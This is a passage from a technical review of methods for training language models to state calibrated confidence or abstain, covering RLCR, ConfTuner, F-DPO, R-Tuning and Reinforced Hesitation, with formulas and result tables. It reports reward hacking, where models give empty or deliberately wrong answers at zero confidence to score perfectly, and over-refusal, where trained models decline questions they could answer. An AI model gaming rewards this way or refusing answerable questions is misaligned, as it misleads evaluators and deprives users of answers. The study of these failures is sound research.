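Temperature scaling and further fine-tuning repair calibration after training has damaged it. A developer can instead change the reward, which under plain RLVR does not depend on the confidence a model states. Damani and colleagues had their model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

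### Correctness minus the Brier score

Under RLCR, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by reporting a confidence q equal to p, its probability of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The optimal strategy therefore involves no trade-off between accuracy and calibration. For example, if one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, the expected reward with honest confidence is 0.49 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

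This result applies only to stated confidence. A model that always gives its most likely answer has a sampling confidence of 100%, as it would under plain RLVR, so RLCR does not protect the calibration of sampling confidence or answer probability.

The formula also suggests that rewarding calibration might reduce accuracy on hard questions before training reaches the optimum. Under RLVR, raising p by 0.1 always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. The incentive to improve on hard questions is therefore weak, though never negative.

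### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Without the reward for correctness, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. This reaches its maximum of zero when p is either 1 or 0, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores as well as a right answer with full confidence, and is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained an RLVR model further on the Brier score alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and ECE were perfect. They prevented this by applying the training only to the tokens of the model's self-analysis and confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%, with an ECE of 0.08.

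Adding a reward for correctness to the log score does not solve the problem. The expected reward for an honest report is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0.30 at p = 0.8 but −0.19 at p = 0.5. It is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it beats an honest attempt throughout that range. Doubling the Brier penalty has a similar effect, because the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative below p = 0.5.

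*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives a general test. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model cannot gain by gaming the reward if three things hold: more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, an honest confidence earns the most, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward of an honest model. The paper proves that these properties are equivalent to

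f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

The equation follows from requiring honest confidence, since the expected reward pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c) must be flat at c = p. The condition at zero protects accuracy. An honest model's expected reward rises with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), and this gap never shrinks as p grows, so checking it at zero confidence is enough. RLCR only just meets this condition, with f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the Brier penalty fails it by lowering f(0) to −1, and the log score fails it because f(c) falls without limit as c approaches zero. The plain RLVR reward meets the honesty requirement only in a weak sense, because stated confidence does not affect it.

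Damani and colleagues showed the log score failing on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. Trained with the log score, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Trained with the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. But the log version did not collapse on ordinary questions, so it remained unclear whether this gaming matters in practice.

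The experiments in *On the effectiveness of reward functions* show that it can. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with different rewards. BigMath and DeepMath contain math problems. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the modified version removes two paragraphs at random.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
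|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and log score | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

On modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that a model gains from gaming the reward when its chance of success is low. The same reward had almost no effect on accuracy on BigMath, even though the model solved under a third of the hard problems there, but it reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath. The theory identifies which rewards a model can game, but it does not predict when a model will learn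 to game them.

Some of this behaviour is close to abstention: the trained model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer might welcome that on hopeless questions, but the collapsed models would also score very well on a test that reports only calibration. Keeping confidence away from zero is another remedy. With a smaller weight on the log score, gaming increases the reward only at confidences below 1/203, and the model trained with that reward kept its accuracy.

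### RLCR on its own kind of question

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, without a penalty for drifting from the base model. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. The RLCR model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They tested on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions, with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other question sets.

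| | Base model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA: Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Other sets: Brier score | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

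On HotpotQA, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered expected calibration error (ECE) only by raising accuracy, since the model's stated confidence was near 100% on almost every answer. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

In Murphy's decomposition, RLVR's Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA consists of 0.14 for miscalibration and 0.23 for uncertainty, with no resolution. Replacing every "100%" with "63%" would therefore have lowered the score to 0.23 without any training. RLCR reached 0.21, so most of its advantage comes from correcting the general level of confidence, and only about 0.02 comes from telling right answers from wrong ones.

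The RLVR model retained information that could separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. That probability was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, because the model settles on an answer during its reasoning and then repeats it with near-certainty. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the RLVR model's answers, had an AUROC of 0.66 and a much lower ECE of 0.07. RLCR's practical advantage is that a single model both answers and states a usable confidence.

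The comparison is not quite even, because the RLVR model was not trained to state a confidence. Damani and colleagues got its confidence by adding a request for one after its finished output. To check how much this mattered, they also gave it the full RLCR prompt, including the request to analyse its uncertainty. Its ECE fell only to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere. The RLCR model without the written analysis had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

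All three models gave a wrong name when asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud. The base model's confidence was 95%, the RLVR model's was 100% and the RLCR model's was 25%. The RLCR model still invented an answer, but its low confidence gave readers a reason to doubt it.

### Error outside the training domain

The average over the six other sets hides large differences between them:

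| Question set | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR was better calibrated than RLVR on four datasets, equal on one and much worse on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues attribute RLVR's good result on CommonsenseQA to luck, because a model whose stated confidence is always near 100% looks calibrated when the questions are easy.

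RLCR was overconfident on the hardest set, SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and underconfident on the easiest, CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%. If its calibration errors within each set all ran in the same direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence seems to stay fairly close to the level that suited its training questions, of which it could answer a little under half. A tester who knew its accuracy on each set and used that as the confidence for every answer in the set would get an average Brier score of 0.17, better than RLCR's 0.21.

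Another check suggests that the model is still overconfident. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidence the model gave to each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA and higher on other datasets, though still lower than RLVR's total.

The results also depend on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR, perhaps because Qwen3's earlier post-training had already fixed its confidence at a high level. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics instead of HotpotQA, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR.

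### Rewards that lean toward certainty or doubt

Every reward that passes the strict form of the test is highest in expectation when the stated confidence is honest, but these rewards differ in how heavily they penalize other confidences. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, since the loss is (q − p)². *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* constructs rewards that penalize the two unequally. One of these, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table shows the expected loss when an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

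| Reward | Loss for stating 90% | Loss for stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

These differences matter only when training falls short of the optimum. In practice, training stops early and networks have limited capacity, so a model may err in whichever direction the reward penalizes less. The paper tested this on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models, and rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident ones. The exception was Qwen3 on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the measurement.

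A developer who considers confident errors especially harmful could therefore choose a reward like the hybrid. But a reward that passes the test for gaming can still produce a less accurate model. Qwen2.5-3B solved 33% of the easy problems when trained on DeepMath with the hybrid, compared with 53% when trained with the reward for correctness alone. The theory does not explain this loss, so the training process probably caused it.

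### The cost in accuracy

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point on the kind of question it trained on. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison with mathematics training and found a larger drop for some models. They also tested their own method, RL-ARC, in which the model outputs two confidences, one in its answer (a) and one in its reasoning (r). The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty proportional to (a − r)² for a right answer and to r² for a wrong one.

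| Model | Mathematics accuracy: RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC | ECE on other subjects: RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

On mathematics, the Llama model was more than seven points less accurate with RLCR than with RLVR. The theorem does not rule this out, because it describes the best possible policy, not the training that leads toward it. The weak incentive on hard questions is one possible cause, since the tests included problems from difficult competitions. Differences of one or two points may be noise, because three of the six mathematics sets contain only a few dozen problems each. On other subjects, some models, including Qwen3 and Llama, were more accurate with RLCR than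 with RLVR.

The Qwen3 results also give clearer evidence that RLVR itself raises stated confidence. On other subjects, ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.48 while accuracy fell from 51.4% to 47.2%. The drop in accuracy explains less than a third of the increase in ECE.

Lee and Lee attribute the success of RL-ARC to the model's assessment of its own reasoning. The formula suggests an additional explanation. Suppose both extra penalties have weight λ. For a given answer confidence a, the best reasoning confidence is pa, and the extra penalty then averages λp(1 − p)a². The best answer confidence is therefore

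a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

which is below p whenever the answer is uncertain. With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best report is 0.4. RL-ARC is thus no longer a proper scoring rule, and its optimum is underconfident. A downward push of this kind would improve ECE on unfamiliar subjects, where models tend to be overconfident, even if the model learned nothing about the quality of its reasoning. AUROC supports this reading for Qwen2.5 and Llama, which had the same AUROC on other subjects under RL-ARC as under RLCR. For Qwen3 it rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so some of the improvement there may reflect better judgement.

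### Training only the stated confidence

A developer can leave the answers alone and train only the number that follows them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with supervised fine-tuning. The model answers a question and then assigns a probability to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. If wᵢ is the probability of stating i%, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

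Σ wᵢ(y − i/100)².

This loss is the Brier score averaged over the confidences the model might state. Li and colleagues prove that it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. The training data need only have each answer marked right or wrong, with no estimate of how confident the model should have been. Because the loss applies to answers that already exist, the model cannot lower it by answering wrongly on purpose.

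Training took 2,000 examples and four minutes on four graphics processors. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before → after | Average ECE on five sets, before → after | Average AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

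All three models trained on HotpotQA with the same loss, but Qwen remained badly miscalibrated even on that dataset. A proper scoring rule determines the optimum, but not how close a particular model will get to it.

The training carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on percentages and then asked it to choose among "high", "medium" and "low". AUROC averaged 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original model. They also trained a Llama model to judge the answers of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Its confidence in those answers had an average ECE of 0.10, against 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A developer can therefore get better-calibrated confidence for a model's answers without access to that model's weights.

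### Reward models that favour confident wording

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of human preferences rather than a check against correct answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether such models reward confidence for its own sake. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. When two copies of the same response differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a score from 7 to 10 than to the one with a score from 0 to 3, even if people had rejected that response. The reward models also ranked the rejected response above the preferred one much more often when the rejected response had a high score and the preferred one had a low score.

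To find out what this bias does in training, Leng and colleagues compared several versions of Llama3-8B. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for RLHF. One version trained on ordinary prompts. Another had some prompts that asked for a confidence, with the reward model left as it was. The remaining two used the same kind of prompts with a correction:

- PPO-M retrains the reward model on responses with added confidence scores, so that it favours high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones.
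- PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It scores the response without its stated confidence s (from 0 to 1), compares that score R with a running average M, and uses the reward R + 2(R − M)(s − 0.5). High confidence then pays only for responses that score above average.

The table shows results on CommonsenseQA when the models answered directly. The last column gives the upper limit on average confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE.

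| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.59 | 0.21 | 93% |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 94% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.56 | 0.12 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.58 | 0.05 | 82% |

The most informative version used confidence prompts and an uncorrected reward model. When the model's stated confidence could affect the reward, it moved to near-certainty. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, the model got 10.5% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.895, so its stated confidence averaged about 100% although roughly nine in ten answers were wrong. The effect was weaker in Mistral-7B, whose ECE on CommonsenseQA was the same with and without the confidence prompts.

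Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but their figures for Llama are mixed. ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, usually because accuracy rose. On CommonsenseQA, for example, ECE fell even though the model probably became slightly more confident.

Both corrections lowered ECE in most tests and roughly preserved conversation quality. But neither gives the model an incentive to state an intermediate confidence such as 70%. PPO-C's reward is linear in s, so the best confidence is 100% for a response whose expected score is above average and 0% for one whose expected score is below. PPO-M trains the reward model only to score high confidence above low confidence, or the reverse. AUROC on CommonsenseQA did not improve under either method, so the gain there came from lower confidence overall. Both methods also rely on the reward model's score for a response, which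 may not reflect whether the response is true.

### Small models and checkable answers

All the models trained in these experiments have about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models know more and may judge their own answers better, but they may also be better at finding ways to game a reward. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

The methods that reward correctness also need a reliable way to mark answers. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because marking errors had made training unstable. On HotpotQA, they counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly. When asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. This counts as wrong because the reference was "Lithuanian-born French". A model trained this way learns how likely its answer is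 to be marked right, which equals how likely the answer is to be true only if the marking is accurate.

The rewards are also designed for replies that contain one answer that is either right or wrong. A medical explanation or a summary of a legal case makes many claims, some much more certain than others, and a single percentage at the end cannot show the reader which claims to doubt.

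## Training for factual answers and for saying "I don't know"

Many developers try to reduce false statements by training a model to prefer true answers, or to decline questions it would get wrong, without rewarding accurate confidence. Both methods can sharply reduce the number of false answers, but few studies of them measure how confident the model is in the false answers that remain.

### Preference pairs built from checked facts

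Ordinary DPO reinforces whatever made raters prefer a response, which may be its confident tone. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers an elaborate answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital to a bare "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, starts from about 80,000 public preference pairs and changes them in four steps:

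1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labels each response as factual or hallucinated.
2. A language model rewrites correct answers so that they contain two or three errors but still sound fluent and confident. This supplies more pairs of true and false responses.
3. Where the preferred response is false and the rejected one is true, the software swaps them.
4. DPO training subtracts a penalty λ from the margin Δ of every pair that sets a true response against a false one.

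For those pairs the loss becomes −ln σ(β(Δ − λ)), and Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. Its slope at a margin of 100 is therefore the same as ordinary DPO's at a margin of 0. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO has almost stopped widening the margin at 50, while F-DPO still widens it at nearly full strength. This might sharpen the model's probabilities further. But the margin adds up over all the tokens of a long response, so a large margin doesn't necessarily mean the model is nearly certain about any single fact.

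The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

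Standard DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO beat standard DPO in every case and improved on the original model in six. However, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned what this judge accepts. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%.

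Chaduvula and colleagues did not measure confidence, but their labelling gives some reason for concern. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable responses as hallucinated. If a model does not know a date, "probably in the 1840s" may therefore get the same label as a precise wrong year, so the labels do not reward hedging over guessing. When the hedged reply is paired with a precise true date, training favours the precise date. Training of this kind could make the remaining errors sound more certain, even as it makes errors rarer.

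### Confidence for each claim in a long answer

A long answer needs a confidence for each claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its answer as a list of claims with a confidence beside each. Software checked the claims against search results.

After teaching the model the format, they trained calibration and factuality separately. For calibration, they used DPO on pairs that contained the same claims with different confidences. The preferred version had high confidence for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and close to zero for unsupported ones. For factuality, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.4 for a true claim and −0.6 for a false one. This reward applied only to the claim tokens, not to the confidences.

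Liu and Wang compared this with joint training, which added a Brier term to the factuality reward. Joint training made the model more accurate, but about 95% of its confidence scores exceeded 0.9. They give two reasons for the high confidence. As true claims became more common, high confidence was right more often. The algorithm also compared whole answers, which differed more in their claims than in how well their confidence scores matched the claims' accuracy.

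The table gives results on FactBench, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last column is the Brier score, a(1 − a), that a model with accuracy a would get if it gave every answer a confidence of a.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| Joint, 8 samples per prompt | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.612 | 0.181 | 0.140 |
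| Joint, 16 samples, reweighted Brier term | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 | 0.188 | 0.135 |
| Separate, calibration stage only | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| Separate, both stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 | 0.195 | 0.132 |

Liu and Wang conclude that joint training fails and separate training works. Separate training did produce confidences that better distinguish true claims from false ones, as measured by AUROC, but joint training had a slightly better Brier score. Assuming that accuracy and Brier score cover the same claims, every version also had a worse Brier score than a constant confidence would get. A developer using separate training would still need to recalibrate its confidences.

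The joint reward was also flawed because it let the model gain by adding worthless claims. The reward for each claim was z + 1 − (z − p)² − 0.6, where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and p is the stated confidence. A false claim with zero confidence therefore added 0.4 to the total. The extra 1 would be harmless if every reply contained exactly one answer, as in RLCR. The experiment shows that this joint reward worked poorly, but it doesn't rule out a joint reward that works.

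The final stage of separate training gives the most direct evidence on whether rewarding truth damages calibration, because it rewarded only true claims and did not train the confidence tokens. It did little harm to stated confidence. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points and ECE fell by 0.023. The accuracy gain alone would lower ECE by about that much in an overconfident model whose average confidence stayed the same. AUROC rose by 0.019 on FactBench and 0.013 on LongFact, another set of long answers, and fell by 0.012 on biographies.

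### The cost of a wrong answer

Under Liu and Wang's factuality reward, a claim with probability p of being true adds p − 0.6 to the reward on average. Including the claim raises the expected reward only if p exceeds 0.6, so the model also learns when to leave a claim out.

The same reasoning applies to whole answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost c. Answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

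p > c / (1 + c).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester solves t = c/(1 + c) for c, the penalty for a wrong answer, and gets c = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. With the 3-point penalty, an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

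Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the question. (Their preprint gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every threshold, it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. A tester can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

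The journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. This scale shows how the rule relates to proper scoring. Suppose a model has confidence q and answers whenever q > t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

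q + (1 − q²)/2 if its answer is right, and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong.

Both equal half the sum of 1 and the RLCR reward. Testing a model at every threshold therefore rewards accurate confidence just as the Brier score does. A single threshold rewards it much less. At t = 0.75, for example, models with confidence 0.76 and 0.99 both answer and earn the same score.

### What dropping answers does to calibration

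Suppose an overconfident model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.99, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 a confidence of 0.80, of which 15 are right. A developer then makes it decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 0.9.

| | All 100 answers | The 50 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 5 |
| Average confidence | 0.895 | 0.99 |
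| ECE | 0.295 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.279 | 0.098 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all improve, but this is a selection effect, because no answer's confidence has changed. A user now sees far fewer false answers, but each of the five that remain still carries 99% confidence. AUROC falls to chance because the developer has already used the difference in confidence to decide which answers to drop.

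Selection works only if the model's confidence has resolution, meaning it separates likely-right answers from likely-wrong ones. The scale of the confidence also matters when the threshold is set from outside. If told to answer only when its confidence is above 75%, this model would answer every question, because its confidence is 80% even on the weaker half. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 3, answering everything would score 60 − 120 = −60, while answering only the better half would score 45 − 15 = 30.

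High accuracy on the questions a model still answers is therefore evidence that it can tell good answers from bad ones, but not that its confidence in those answers is calibrated.

### Training a model to decline

Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning, an early method for training models to say "I don't know", in late 2023. *Alignment for Honesty* pursued the same goal at about the same time. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a developer using R-Tuning asks the model a set of questions and marks its answers. The training target is the correct answer for each question the model got right and "I don't know" for each one it got wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these targets.

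This procedure could in principle produce a calibrated signal. Suppose the model gets 40% of a group of questions right and can't tell which ones. Then 60% of the targets in that group are "I don't know", and the log loss is lowest when the model gives that reply a probability of 0.6, which is the model's true chance of error. If the software always picks the most likely reply, the model declines to answer when its chance of being right is below about one half, a threshold the developer didn't choose.

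An and colleagues argue that labeling questions as known or unknown by whether the model answers them correctly produces noisy labels, because some right answers are lucky guesses and some wrong ones are only badly formatted. They train a probe to separate known from unknown questions and keep the quarter of the examples farthest from the probe's boundary. They score the model with an F1 from 0 to 100 that combines how well it answers what it knew and declines what it did not. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3 8B scored 58.7 with R-Tuning and up to 64.0 with their filter. But the questions near the boundary are the ones that teach a model to give "I don't know" an intermediate probability. Removing them may improve decisions while making that probability more extreme, which F1 scores do not measure.

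*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model answers each question ten times and marks each reply "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counting as abstaining. Software then groups the replies by meaning. A reply earns the confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five members, or marked "unsure" and its group has fewer.

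Training also required a second reward, for correct answers. Without it, the model abstained on almost every question, because a strange wrong answer marked "unsure" earned the full confidence reward. Models trained on the Brier score alone exploit their reward in the same way.

The confidence reward trains a model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer across samples, so it promotes honesty more than calibration. If a model repeats the same misconception in nine replies out of ten, the reward favours "sure" for all nine. The reward for correctness may also concentrate the samples on one answer, which would make "sure" the rewarded label more often, even when that answer is wrong.

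### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, modify RLVR to penalize wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, so answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). They call the method Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each penalty.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics.

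| Penalty λ | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

With a penalty of 1, the model's share of right answers fell by one point and its share of errors fell by about five. Random refusals would have left its accuracy at 88.6%, so the model can distinguish problems it is likely to get wrong. With a penalty of 10, right answers fell by about 26 points and errors by 9. If training did not otherwise change the answers, the model would have got about three quarters of the declined problems right. That is below the 91% threshold, so declining them was reasonable on average at that penalty, but it would be excessive for a user who loses little from an error.

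A higher penalty can also make training fail. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small Qwen3 model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to decline every puzzle, which scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 when evaluated with a penalty of 20, so declining everything was far from the best strategy.

Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their mathematics models with an RLCR-style model that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors were not penalized, and Reinforced Hesitation did better when they were. This suggests that training for one known penalty has practical advantages over training a model to give general-purpose confidence estimates. However, users learn less from the resulting model, because an answer shows only that its confidence was probably above one threshold.

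### Over-refusal

A model can also learn to decline questions it would have answered correctly. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank questions from Pararel, then tested it on other kinds of questions. The table shows the share of all questions the model answered correctly, counting abstentions as incorrect.

| Question set | Original model | R-Tuning | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
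| Pararel | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (school science) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

R-Tuning lowered scores by 8 points on the kind of question it was trained on and by 26 to 51 points on other kinds. An and Xu's F1 scores imply that the R-Tuned model declined more than half of the TriviaQA questions, including about half or more of those the original model had answered correctly. The confidence reward lowered scores less, but the drop on Natural Questions was still 15 points.

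Much of this over-refusal seems to come from the unfamiliar style of the questions. When An and colleagues trained a model with R-Tuning on TriviaQA's training questions, its F1 score for answering known TriviaQA questions was 77, compared with 48 for the model trained on Pararel. The two studies graded answers differently, so the exact gap is uncertain, but its size suggests that R-Tuning partly teaches a model which kinds of question to decline, and that this does not carry over to new kinds.

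### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Behavioural calibration could let one model serve users with different tolerances for error, if the model follows the threshold in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models do so, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of post-training. All the prompts contained the scoring rule, and half also told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 short factual questions that the models declined to answer.

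| Stated threshold | Rule only | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

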